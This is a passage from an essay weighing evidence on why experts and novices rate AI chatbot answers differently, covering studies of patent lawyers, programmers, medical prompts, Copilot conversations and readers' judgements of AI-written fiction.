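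This gives some support to the claim that people need a little knowledge before a model can help them much. It doesn't show whether experts gain less, because the study included none. Students counted as "advanced" if they got eight of 15 questions right on the first test. A test for a straight-line trend could also miss a peak, since a benefit that rises and then falls can average out to no trend.

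Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT, compared with nine in the ChatGPT group, so those who remained may not have been comparable. The paper is also inconsistent about how it measured skill with AI. It lists this skill among the things students assessed in themselves before the study, but later says that nobody asked them to assess it and that the measure came from their behaviour. However it was measured, this skill may partly be domain expertise, because checking a reply for accuracy takes some knowledge of the subject.

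Most of the students (69%) said they liked to learn with language models, but that preference correlated only weakly with their skill with AI (0.26). Some students who were bad at using ChatGPT still preferred it.

### Patent lawyers with and without the tool

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with professionals, gives better evidence about the most knowledgeable users. It followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. A random two-thirds got an AI drafting assistant that Google had not yet released. The lawyers drafted part of a patent application for a fictional product after about ten days and again after about 90. Attorneys from another firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI.

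Lawyers with the assistant scored 0.34 standard deviations higher at ten days and 0.38 higher at 90 days. A difference of 0.34 would move a lawyer up about ten places in a ranking of 100. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience improved more than senior lawyers did.

That fits the claim that experts gain less, but it also fits the simpler idea that people gain more the less they know. Even a first-year patent lawyer knows much more about patents than an inventor who has never read one. The experiment included nobody with as little knowledge as that inventor, so it can't show whether the benefit peaks at partial knowledge or declines steadily as knowledge increases.

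At the end, all the lawyers also corrected a draft without AI. The researchers had generated this draft with AI and filled it with errors of substance and style, so the task is close to a test of how well people detect a model's mistakes. The errors included "patent profanity", patent lawyers' term for words such as "must" or "essential" that needlessly narrow what the patent protects. Seniors who had used the assistant for three months scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who hadn't. Juniors showed no average difference, but according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, those who had used AI had more strong scores and also more low ones.

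So the juniors gained most from the assistant but didn't become better at finding errors without it. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor calls AI a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". The juniors' larger gains are awkward for the partial-knowledge view. If people benefit from a model because they can check its output, the seniors, who are better at checking, should have benefited more, but their drafts improved less. Perhaps the seniors had less room to improve, or the assistant's suggestions were good enough to need little checking.

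The result for juniors is uncertain. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper, reports that only 24 juniors completed the correction task and that seven of them had worked without AI. One or two unusual people could change the average of such a small group. Google also made the tool, paid for the study and employed six of its seven authors. Blind grading partly protects the scores from Google's interest in the result, but it does not protect the choice of tasks.

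### Programmers on projects they know well

The expert's loss in the worked example resembles a result from METR's first trial, in which experienced programmers were slower when they could use AI but believed they had been faster. Becker and colleagues let the programmers choose whether to use AI on tasks that allowed it, so the programmers could have avoided the loss by using it only when stuck. But that works only if people can tell when a model will help, and these programmers apparently couldn't. Economists and machine learning researchers were also wrong, predicting that AI would cut the time by 39% and 38% respectively.

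Unnoticed errors were probably not the main problem, because the projects had strict standards, another developer usually reviewed the code, and the finished work rarely contained mistakes. In the worked example, a rejected answer does no harm, whereas a programmer has to spend time reading a suggestion, finding the fault and fixing it. If this takes long enough, even someone who catches every error can be worse off using a model.

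The programmers' opinions don't fit the example either, because the expert in it perceives a small loss, while the programmers perceived a gain. An expert's high rating therefore doesn't prove that the model helped.

An earlier trial at Google gave the opposite result. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports that among 96 engineers given a complex task in the summer of 2024, those with AI features took about 21% less time, though the estimate was imprecise. One possible reason for the difference is that the Google engineers were experts in programming but not in that particular task, while METR's programmers knew their own projects well. If so, the contrast supports the partial-knowledge view. But the trials also used different tools and different kinds of tasks, and the Google engineers who spent more hours a day on code were faster with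 AI. If daily practice is a sign of expertise, that is evidence against the claim that models become less useful at the highest levels of expertise.

The slowdown METR found in its first trial is no longer a good guide to what experts gain from AI, since the ten programmers who returned for the second trial were probably faster with it. The second trial's 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The recruits came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer, but the two groups can't be treated as novices and experts, since the median programmer in the trial had ten years' experience.

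The estimates for both groups are probably too low. METR reports that 30% to 50% of the programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps experts most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made programmers less willing to work without AI.

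Newer models have probably increased the gain further. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains models. People using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Everyone had AI, so the pilot doesn't measure the gain over working alone. But people worked nearly twice as fast with the newer model, so an expert who lost time with the models of early 2025 may well save time now.

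### Looking for the peak

No experiment seems to have shown directly that people with partial knowledge benefit most from a model. Many experiments compare only two groups, such as juniors and seniors, but at least three are needed to show that the benefit rises and then falls as knowledge increases.

Studies that compare workers of different skill in the same job have often found that the least skilled workers gain the most. Riva and colleagues describe the introduction of an AI assistant for 5,172 customer-support agents, who resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced agents improved by 30%, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and their quality fell a little. The worked example gives the same pattern when errors do little harm, and a mistake in a support chat usually does less harm than a wrong drug dose. But even the weakest agents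 knew something about their company's products, so they may not have been novices in the sense the view requires.

The clearest sign that partial knowledge helps comes from a trial of people working just outside their field. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 consultants data science tasks that were beyond the consultants' own skills and that ChatGPT couldn't solve by itself. Consultants who had ChatGPT and some training in using it did better than those without, though not as well as expert data scientists. They must have contributed something that the model lacked. But the trial didn't give ChatGPT to complete novices or experts, so it can't show that either would have gained less. The consultants with ChatGPT also did better work without gaining new knowledge, since they were no better at technical questions afterwards.

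*AI Cut Writing Time 75% but Couldn't Close the Expertise Gap* describes the closest thing to a direct test of this view, a Harvard Business School study in which 78 employees at IG Group, a trading firm, wrote investment analysis articles. Twelve were web analysts who did this work every day, 26 were marketing specialists with related knowledge, and 40 were technology specialists with no background in the subject. AI cut writing time by 75% and planning time by 66%, but the people who knew the subject still produced better work.

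That doesn't mean the analysts gained most, because they would presumably have written better articles without AI too. The partial-knowledge view predicts that AI improved the marketing specialists' articles more than either of the other groups'. The view could hold for quality but not for time saved, if the analysts saved as many hours as everyone else.

Satisfaction scores would not reveal such a peak in usefulness even if it existed. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a study in which people did legal tasks with GPT-4. Only the less skilled participants produced better work with it, but both they and the more skilled participants reported that AI made the tasks more satisfying. Participants could also identify the tasks on which AI had improved the work, mainly contract drafting. So people may be fairly good judges of whether a model improved their work and still enjoy using it when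 it didn't.

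## The view that experts and novices get different answers

Experts and novices who use the same chatbot rarely type the same prompt, so they rarely get the same answer. Their ratings may differ only because the answers do, even if both judge accurately and by the same standard. This may be why Eden disagreed with the reader who got perfect transcriptions of the same clipping.

This view could explain why experts would rate a model either higher or lower than novices do. Experts' knowledge may help them ask well, which should get them better answers, or lead them to ask harder questions, which should get them worse ones. Both effects can act on the same person.

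### Asking in an expert's words

A shibboleth is a word or pronunciation that shows who belongs to a group. *LLM Shibboleths determine AI effectiveness* applies the idea to prompts. Language models learn from text in which confused beginners ask questions that make little sense, and from text in which experts ask for the one fact they lack. The model replies according to which kind of text the wording of a question resembles.

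The developer who wrote the essay asked a chatbot "what can cause runny nose" and got general information with warnings to see a doctor. Asking for "runny nose differential diagnosis" produced the detailed medical answer the developer wanted. A differential diagnosis is a doctor's list of the conditions that could explain a symptom, so the second prompt changed the kind of answer requested as well as the tone. The model may simply have done what it was asked.

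The essay's other example is a developer who had long experience with backend code, which stores and processes data out of the user's sight, but was new to frontend code, which runs what the user sees. In the backend, they told the AI coding tool Cursor to add a field called "deleted_at", make the existing functions account for it, and then add a command to "soft-delete" a record, which means marking it as deleted without erasing it. This worked well. In the frontend, they could only ask for a certain request to wait until the user had logged in, and Cursor produced tangled code that they called completely useless.

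This is a better comparison than most anecdotes because one person used the same tool for both jobs. But the backend requests contained a design as well as jargon, so someone who described the design in plain words, such as "when a customer deletes an order, hide it but keep it, and store the time", might have got equally good code.

The developer's opinion of the frontend code also fell as they learned more and had to fix its bugs, which fits the view that novices miss errors. Another of their experiences doesn't fit the shibboleth argument. An AI tutor impressed them with its explanation of the Carnot cycle, a thermodynamics topic they half knew, but the models produced nonsense on olympiad mathematics, where the developer had extensive experience and presumably the right vocabulary. Models have since become far better at mathematics, but in 2025 an expert's vocabulary wasn't enough to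 get a good answer to a hard question.

### Vocabulary or missing facts

In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether beginners' prompts fail because they use the wrong words or leave out information. They analysed 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. Each student saw examples of what a small program should do and had to describe the program well enough for a model to write it.

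To test the effect of vocabulary, Lucchetti and colleagues replaced technical terms in the prompts one at a time and had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 write the code again. Replacing students' non-standard terms with the correct ones did not reliably improve the results. Some wrong terms made the results worse, such as calling a list a "set", which is a different data structure.

Missing facts seemed to matter much more. Students' last prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every fact the task needed, and 40% of the time when at least one was missing. One student described in plain words how to add up a grocery bill with tax, but the program failed because the prompt didn't mention rounding to two decimal places. The program worked after the student added that instruction.

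The comparison between complete and incomplete prompts shows only a correlation, because students who included everything may also have written better prompts in other ways. The models are also old, and a current one might infer that a grocery bill needs rounding. But no model can reliably infer which other medicines a user takes.

Outside experiments, lay wording and missing information usually occur together. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) describes patients' questions as short, in lay vocabulary, and missing clinical context that a doctor would have to ask about. The exam questions that researchers often use to test models are long and technical and include all the necessary information. If a model does worse on patients' questions, we can't tell from that difference alone whether the wording or the omissions caused it.

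Wording may matter more when a chatbot searches the web before it answers. The developer found that Perplexity, an AI search service, often summarised forum posts by confused beginners, whose phrasing most resembled the developer's own. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) removed the search step by giving eight models the same trial summaries for both technical and plain wordings of a question. The plain versions replaced "uterine carcinosarcoma" with "womb cancer", for example. When a model answered the same question twice, its two answers agreed about the evidence 76.1% of the time for technical wording and 75.5% for plain wording. Plain wording therefore had little effect on consistency, but these figures don't show whether the answers were equally good.

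Experts and novices may get very different answers when the model does the searching. According to Yun and colleagues, an earlier study by Wu and colleagues found that medical experts' queries got better-supported answers than the public's. Sources fully supported GPT-4's answers to only 30% of the public's queries. But the experts may have asked about different things, so wording is not the only possible cause.

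### Harder questions

Experts can already answer the easy questions in their field, so they often ask chatbots hard ones. Fewer people have written about questions near the limit of current knowledge, some of what they wrote is wrong, and the answers may not exist yet. This could easily outweigh the advantage experts get from phrasing their questions well.

Suppose again that a model is wrong on 5% of basic questions and 20% of hard ones, but that leaving an important fact out of the question doubles both error rates.

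| Question | Wrong answers when the prompt is complete | Wrong answers when a fact is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5% | 10% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% |

A novice who asks basic questions and leaves out facts might get wrong answers 10% of the time, while an expert who asks hard questions and includes the relevant facts might get them 20% of the time. The expert would get fewer wrong answers than the novice if both asked the same kind of question, but gets more overall because the expert's questions are harder. Lower ratings from experts in everyday use therefore wouldn't refute the shibboleth argument.

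Better models may not remove the difference between the answers experts and novices get. Prompts for missing details may help novices with basic questions, but experts may move on to problems they wouldn't have tried with an older model.

### What happened in 25,033 conversations

Palta and colleagues looked for a link between users' expertise, the answers they got and their satisfaction in ordinary Copilot conversations. They had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, read only the user's side of each conversation and rate the user's expertise as novice, beginner, intermediate, proficient or expert. The model then rated Copilot's replies on the same scale. Its instructions described novices as people who may ask vague questions or start from incorrect assumptions, and experts as people who can use specialised terms. The model might therefore classify a doctor who typed "what can cause runny nose"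 as a novice.

A model also estimated users' satisfaction from the conversation. It scored signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction, then subtracted the second score from the first to give a result between −100 and 100. The result turned negative when the user's expertise was one level above the reply's, and it kept falling as the gap widened. The gap accounted for about 11% of the variation in satisfaction.

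The effect appeared mainly in complex tasks, in which people wanted to apply, analyse, evaluate or create something. In those tasks, the correlation between satisfaction and how far the user's expertise exceeded the reply's was −0.29. In simple tasks, which needed only recall or understanding, it was −0.04, or practically zero. That makes sense if depth matters only for some requests. A basic answer is enough for a pharmacist who wants a drug's brand name, but it may not be enough for one who wants to compare two treatments.

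The figures also count against a strong version of the shibboleth argument. GPT-4-Turbo rated 77% of replies as proficient or expert and 64% of users as novices. Even if every user above novice level had received a proficient or expert reply, that would account for only 36 of the 77 percentage points. The other 41 must have gone to novices, so nearly two-thirds of novices, at minimum, got a proficient or expert reply. By GPT-4-Turbo's judgment, then, plain wording did not usually lead to a beginner's answer.

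Three of the researchers checked the model's expertise labels on 150 conversations. They found the five levels too hard to tell apart, so they merged them into three. With three levels, they agreed with the model's labels at least 70% of the time.

The result is only a correlation and could have other explanations. A user who corrects Copilot's mistake shows knowledge and displeasure in the same message, so the pattern could arise because experts notice errors. Low-level replies may also simply be bad ones that might annoy any user. The model rated 17% of replies as novice level, which its instructions associated with vagueness, irrelevance and incorrect assumptions.

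Satisfaction may also depend on the subject. Proficient and expert users appeared mostly in conversations about technical subjects. One of these, mathematics and logic, was the only subject out of ten with negative average satisfaction, at −11. Some knowledgeable users may have been unhappy because Copilot was bad at mathematics in June 2024, regardless of the level its answers were written for.

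### Changing only the answer

Researchers can test whether different answers cause different ratings by keeping the person and the question the same and changing the answer. Park and colleagues did this in *ExPerT*. Students wrote their own questions about chemistry, computing and business, and stated how much they knew about each one. They then rated two answers without knowing that the model had fitted one of them to their stated expertise. The model had instructions to give novices simple, concrete explanations and experts dense, rigorous ones. The fitted answers averaged 4.36 out of 5, and the ordinary ones 3.71.

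Sixteen of the 40 students later returned to rate a newer model's answers to their old questions. Answers fitted to the expertise they had reported averaged 4.01. Answers fitted to the system's estimate of their expertise, based on the question and their typing rhythm, averaged 3.98, and ordinary answers averaged 3.59.

| Reported expertise | Questions | Ordinary answers | Fitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
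| Novice | 291 | 3.60 | 4.08 |
| Beginner | 72 | 3.49 | 4.15 |
| Intermediate | 90 | 3.66 | 3.67 |
| Proficient | 44 | 3.57 | 3.89 |
| Expert | 25 | 3.52 | 4.28 |

Changing the answer can move a rating by about 0.4 points, but the ordinary answers scored between 3.49 and 3.66 at every level of expertise, with no clear trend, even though the students had worded the questions themselves. If experts' wording had drawn better answers, experts should have rated the ordinary answers higher, unless harder questions or stricter standards cancelled the advantage. Helpfulness scores in the main study were also nearly equal across levels. Among these students, there was almost no gap between experts' and novices' ratings that different answers could explain.

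Park and colleagues also didn't try mismatched answers, such as showing a novice an answer meant for an expert, so it is hard to tell whether students liked the match or whether the extra instructions improved the answers in general. But intermediate users gained nothing, perhaps because ordinary answers already suited them, which suggests that the match matters.

### Experts who ask like everyone else

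Experts' subject knowledge can improve the answers they get only if they use it in their prompts. In the building-energy study by Jung and colleagues, which grouped people by their knowledge of home energy and their skill with AI, those who knew the subject apparently put little of that knowledge into their prompts. A model scored how much technical knowledge appeared in each participant's messages, from 0 to 1, and no group averaged more than 0.05. Prompt length didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

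GPT-4o's replies did not differ significantly between the groups on any of seven aspects of home energy, including cost and technical knowledge. The prompts did not differ measurably either, so people skilled with AI probably got better results because of how they used the answers.

People who knew the subject were no less impressed by these similar answers. 82% of them agreed that the chatbot could give expert-level support, compared with 73% of those who knew less, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

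However, everyone had the same task and the same data about one house, so experts had little chance to ask harder questions of their own. The answers may be less similar when people choose what to ask.

### Swapping the prompts

A better test would have experts and novices rate answers to each other's prompts as well as their own. Researchers could give pharmacists and people without medical training the same case notes, perhaps about someone who takes a blood thinner and wants a painkiller for a sore back. Each participant would write a prompt, and one model would answer each prompt several times, because its answers vary. Both groups would then rate a random mixture of the answers without seeing the prompts. They would all know the case, so they could judge whether an answer meets the patient's needs even if someone else wrote the prompt.

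Suppose the average ratings out of 5 look like this.

| Raters | Answers to novices' prompts | Answers to experts' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Experts | 3.4 | 4.0 |

In everyday use, people rate only the answers to their own prompts, so a company would see 4.4 from novices and 4.0 from experts, a gap of 0.4. But when both groups rate the answers to novices' prompts, the gap is 1.0. In this example, the experts' better prompts shrink the gap by more than half. If both groups gave the same score to each set of answers, the gap in everyday ratings would come entirely from differences between the answers.

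A study that gives everyone the same case can't measure the effect of harder questions, so researchers would also need a round in which people ask questions from their own work. In another round, experts could rewrite novices' prompts in technical terms without adding any facts. If the rewritten prompts got better answers, that would show that vocabulary itself affects answer quality.

None of the experiments above does all of this, but two medical studies come close to the rewriting round, though they measured diagnostic accuracy instead of human ratings. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, produced six versions of each of 400 real hospital cases, keeping the facts the same but changing the style. One style imitated a patient with little education and another a patient who knew medical terms. Each of five leading models varied in accuracy by less than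 three percentage points across the styles. For instance, Claude Fable 5.2 scored between 97.5% and 98.2% in Chinese.

This is good evidence that plain wording alone doesn't have to lead a current model to a worse diagnosis. It is weaker evidence against the runny-nose example, because Xia told the models to give a diagnosis, alternatives, next steps and warning signs every time. That instruction made it hard for them to give one patient vague reassurance and another a detailed list. Real patients also rarely provide all the facts.

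Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, found a much larger effect in 12 small open models. The models answered 63.5% of 1,000 exam questions correctly when the case was written in a clinician's voice. That fell to 54.6% when a patient described the case and also talked about money and work, and to 53.1% when the patient talked about family and tradition. In one case, the clinical version said "no hallucinations", while the patient mentioned not seeing "phantoms or spirits". Most of the models took the patient's version as a sign of Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations.

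The models' size may explain part of the difference from Xia's result, but Xia's three weaker models didn't vary significantly with style either. In the study by Singh and colleagues, the patients' accounts were also more than twice as long as the clinical ones and often contained extra details, so wording may not be the only cause.

When Singh and colleagues had each model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical summary and then answer from the summary, the gap roughly halved. A chatbot may therefore be able to supply some of an expert's phrasing for a novice. But rewriting can't recover a symptom that the patient never mentioned, and the models sometimes invented plausible details in their summaries.

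## The view that experts and novices judge by different standards

Suppose the pharmacist and the neighbour read the same correct answer, two plain sentences long, about whether two medicines are safe together. The neighbour rates it highly because it settles whether to take both tablets tonight. The pharmacist doesn't, because it leaves out which patients are exceptions. Neither has made a mistake, since they wanted to know different things.

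According to this view, experts' low ratings are no more accurate than novices' high ones, because the two groups value different things. If the pharmacist explained the exceptions, the neighbour might reply that none applied and keep the same rating.

Fiction is a useful test of this view. A short story contains few facts to get wrong, so when experts and novices disagree about one, little of the disagreement can come from experts noticing more factual errors. But a story can have other flaws that some readers miss, such as stale phrases.

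### How two readers can rank the same texts in opposite order

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, describe a reader's opinion of a text as a weighted sum. Each text has a value on every feature, such as readability, and each reader gives every feature a weight. With only two features, the sum is

score = (weight on readability × readability) + (weight on theme × theme)

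Suppose a novice gives readability a weight of 0.7 and theme 0.3, while an expert does the reverse.

| Text | Readability | Theme | Novice's score | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

The novice prefers A and the expert prefers B, even though they agree on how readable each text is and how well it develops its theme. Anyone who gives readability a weight above about 0.57 will prefer A.

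### What 101 readers seemed to value

Marco and colleagues combined five earlier studies in which 101 readers had scored 1,471 stories and film synopses, some written by people and some by language models. They measured 17 features of each text, including sentence length, range of vocabulary and topics, and changes of mood.

For each reader, the researchers took pairs of texts that the reader had scored differently. They trained a program to predict which text the reader preferred from the differences between the texts' features. They then measured how much each feature contributed to the predictions and used the results to sort the readers into two groups. The sorting used no information about expertise, but most of the lay readers were in one group and most of the critics and professional writers were in the other. There were literature students in both groups.

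In the mostly lay group, choices depended more on readability, sentence structure and vocabulary. These readers often preferred the AI's film synopses, which scored as easier to read despite having longer and more complex sentences. In the mostly expert group, choices depended more on range of topics, rhetorical variety, sentence rhythm and mood. The texts that experts liked were less cheerful, and their neighbouring sentences were less closely related.

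These results don't give the actual weights. A method closer to a plain weighted sum predicted readers' choices less well, so Marco and colleagues used one that allows features to interact. It shows how much a feature matters to a reader but not whether the reader wants more or less of it. They used the texts each group liked to work that out separately.

More seriously, the lay readers and the critics never scored the same texts. Marco and colleagues report how often readers preferred the AI's texts in four of the five studies.

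| Readers | Human texts | AI texts | Preferred the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Synopses by average writers | Synopses by a small model | 58% |
| 10 literature students | 5 stories | 60 stories by 12 models | 23% |
| 6 critics | Synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | Synopses by GPT-4 | 13% |
| 7 critics and writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* | Stories by three older models | 2% |

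The critics compared AI with much better human writing than the business students did, so the students might also have chosen Pron over GPT-4. The difference in what the groups seemed to value may also come from the texts they read. If those texts are all equally readable, readability can't help predict a reader's choices, however much the reader cares about it.

### Trained writers and lay readers judge the same pairs

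A later experiment avoided this problem by showing both groups the same pairs of texts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) both report this experiment. They use the same expert judgements, so the 2026 paper doesn't independently confirm the 2025 one, but it adds interviews with the writers and an analysis of the reasons readers gave. Both papers originally used 131 lay readers, and a revised version of the 2025 paper reports on 516.

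The experts were 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. They and three models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. Writers and models received the same instructions, with 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a summary of what should happen in the passage. Readers then chose the better written of two passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The 28 writers were also the expert judges, but never judged their own work.

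For 30 living authors, the researchers also *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on selected texts. They bought each author's books, cut them into short passages, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. For each author, they then trained a separate copy of the model to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They left out the passages that the writers and models had to imitate.

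Chakrabarty and Dhillon counted a pair as a win for whichever text most of its judges preferred. When the models had only the instructions, experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs and lay readers in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 percentage points. After fine-tuning, experts preferred the AI's text in 62.2% of pairs and lay readers in 68.9%, a gap of 6.7 points.

### How far the gap closed

The gap narrowed less than those figures suggest. Three experts and five lay readers judged each pair, and a two-to-one vote counted the same as a unanimous one. The revised 2025 paper, which has a larger lay sample, counts every judgement separately and reports a gap of 30 points before fine-tuning and 12 after.

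| AI text | Experts chose the AI | General readers chose the AI | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 19.3% | 62.1% | 42.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | 19.3% | 50.3% | 31.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructions only | 43.3% | 59.7% | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 57.8% | 69.9% | 12.1 |

The gap that remained after fine-tuning could have been due to chance in the group of 131 lay readers, but this is very unlikely in the group of 516. The larger group chose the fine-tuned text in 70% of judgements, compared with about 61% in the smaller one.

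The gap also depended heavily on the model. It was only about four points larger for Claude, which was not fine-tuned, than for the fine-tuned GPT-4o. A figure for how much experts and lay readers differ about AI writing therefore means little unless the model is specified. All three models tested in this experiment are now old.

### Readers who disagree among themselves

If readers in a group share a standard, they should mostly agree. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On writing quality, the experts' kappa was 0.41 when the models had only instructions and 0.67 after fine-tuning. For the 131 lay readers, it was 0.15 and 0.07.

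The experts' agreement was 0.67 even though, in that part of the experiment, their preferences overall were split fairly evenly between human and AI text. They must therefore have agreed on which pairs had the better AI passage. This suggests that they were judging each passage by a shared standard rather than favoring one kind of writer.

The lay readers don't seem to have shared a standard. Marco and colleagues' model allows for this because each reader can have different weights. One lay reader may want a clear plot while another wants strong feelings. Carelessness would also produce low agreement. The experts earned $75 for judging the quality of ten pairs, and the lay readers earned about $15 an hour. The researchers excluded people who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison or gave reasons that didn't fit their choices, but this wouldn't remove every careless reader.

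### Removing flaws or pleasing everyone

The large shrinkage of the gap after fine-tuning suggests that experts had been reacting to flaws that lay readers missed or didn't mind. If different standards were the only cause of the gap, and fine-tuning only removed visible flaws, the gap should not have shrunk so much, because experts would still have wanted things that lay readers didn't care about.

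The experts' comments support this. In one passage by GPT-4o, a man comes out as gay by email. The passage compares his subject lines to "tarot cards predicting his fate" and says his weeks stretch out like an overcooked noodle. All three experts preferred the human version, and each objected to at least one of these comparisons.

Such habits also make AI writing recognisable. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the AI passages written from instructions alone and 3% of those written after fine-tuning. When the AI passages were written without fine-tuning, experts had about a 69% chance of preferring a passage that scored low on Pangram's scale and a 31% chance of preferring one that scored high. For general readers, the chance was 44% for a low-scoring passage and 56% for a high-scoring one, so they slightly preferred writing that looked more like AI text.

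But Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that the density of clichés accounts for only about 16% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices. Together, the three stylistic features they examined account for about a quarter. The experts were probably reacting to other qualities too, and these could be matters of taste.

Defenders of the standards view can reply that fine-tuning did more than remove flaws, and may have satisfied both standards. In the example above, suppose A is the AI's first attempt and B is the human text. If a fine-tuned text, C, scores 8 for readability and 9 for theme, the novice gives it 8.3 and the expert 8.7. Both now prefer it to B, although their weights haven't changed.

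A novice who misses a flaw can also make the same choice as one with different tastes. Suppose the novice has the expert's weights but doesn't notice the clichés in A, and so gives its theme an 8 instead of a 4. The novice's score for A is then 8.0, above B's 7.1. Researchers can't tell these two novices apart from their choices alone, but they could point out the clichés and ask again. The novice who had missed them should switch to B, while the one who cares mostly about readability should not.

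In their written reasons, lay readers often praised text that "flows well" or was easy to follow. Experts wrote more, 126 words on average compared with 79, and discussed the narrator's voice, imagery and rhythm. One expert preferred a fine-tuned model's version of the coming-out passage, praising its distinctive voice and internet slang. A lay reader had to reread that version and preferred the simple language of the human one. A difference in taste explains this disagreement more easily than a missed flaw does.

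Another comment is harder to classify. A lay reader complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for very long sentences. The reader may have disliked them, which is a matter of taste, or may have thought they made the imitation worse, which would be a mistake caused by not knowing Wallace's work.

An expert and a lay reader both preferred the fine-tuned model's imitation of the novelist Marilynne Robinson. The expert explained how repeated sentence patterns created its rhythm, and the lay reader called it "very poetic". They may have had different standards that the text met, or they may have liked the same thing and only the expert could explain why.

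Experts don't always apply the standards they believe in. In a later interview, one writer admitted looking mainly for readability and worried about having chosen the easier text over the more original one. Short passages without context may encourage this. An expert who judged whole novels might care more about plot and character, which are hard to show in 450 words.

### Therapists who preferred the model's answers

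Wang and colleagues found that therapists were no harder to please than general users when rating answers to mental health questions, which is evidence against the view that experts have stricter standards. The study took 90 questions from a public forum and paired a licensed therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The raters, 150 users and 23 licensed therapists, did not know that AI had written any of the answers.

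Users and therapists both rated the models' answers higher for clarity, relevance, support and respect, and liked them more overall. Therapists also rated them higher for professional acceptability, which users weren't asked about. The models' answers scored higher in all 18 of the therapists' comparisons, but only three of the differences remain significant under a strict correction for running many tests. Wang and colleagues tested the two groups separately, so their results don't show whether therapists favoured the models less than users did.

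The human answers were also easy to beat. Therapists had written them for strangers on a message board, and the answers were much shorter than the models'. Most of the survey questions were about manner, which a patient can judge about as well as a therapist. Experts and users might disagree more about whether the advice would help someone recover.

The models' answers scored lower on a standard readability formula, yet users rated them as clearer. This seems to conflict with Marco and colleagues' finding that lay readers care about readability. A formula that counts syllables and words per sentence may not measure what people mean by a clear answer, or people may want different things from advice than from fiction. Either way, weights estimated from readers of stories may not predict well how people rate a chatbot's advice.

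Users who had been in therapy for less than a year favoured ChatGPT's answers less strongly than users who had never been in therapy did, but there was no such difference for Gemini's answers.

### Professional stake and knowing the source

Experts may also rate AI lower because it threatens their work or because they dislike the idea of it. Their ratings would then reflect their attitude to AI, rather than noticing more errors or judging the text by a different standard.

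The therapists seemed much less favourable to AI when asked about it directly than when rating unlabelled answers. Only about a quarter would recommend language models to patients even for general information, and 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend them for the kind of advice patients get in therapy. Similarly, users rated the models' answers higher, but 76% said in the same survey that they would rather seek help from a human therapist.

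These figures don't prove prejudice, because they come from different questions. A therapist can, without contradiction, like one model's answer to one question but not want to send a suicidal patient to a chatbot. Many of the therapists worried about incorrect or harmful advice. Wang and colleagues checked the answers for harmful content before the survey but didn't measure their accuracy. Users may also want someone who remembers them and is accountable for mistakes.

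Hiding the source doesn't always prevent prejudice, because experts can sometimes guess it. The three doctors in Hannover recognised nearly all of the chatbot's replies. The writers in the fine-tuning experiment may also have recognised some AI passages and marked them down for that reason. If so, fine-tuning could have closed much of the gap by making the AI passages harder to recognise, even if it did little to improve the prose. The writers gave detailed reasons that referred to the text, but they may have found those reasons after making their choice.

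The therapists' ratings are some evidence against a strong effect of this kind. Therapists and users correctly identified the sources of both answers to a question about 45% to 60% of the time, compared with 16% for random guesses. Many therapists could therefore recognise the AI's answers when asked, but as a group they still rated them higher. However, they were asked about authorship only after they had finished rating, and may not have suspected AI until then. Users who could tell the difference gave ratings similar to those of users who couldn't, but Wang and colleagues had too few therapists to make the same comparison among them.

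The writers had a stake in the result, but this didn't stop them from preferring the fine-tuned AI when they couldn't easily recognise it. They chose it in most of their judgements. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them a few weeks later, after showing them pairs in which someone had preferred AI to their work and pairs in which they had preferred AI themselves. One called the news "deeply distressing", and another explained that "you want to always be picking the person".

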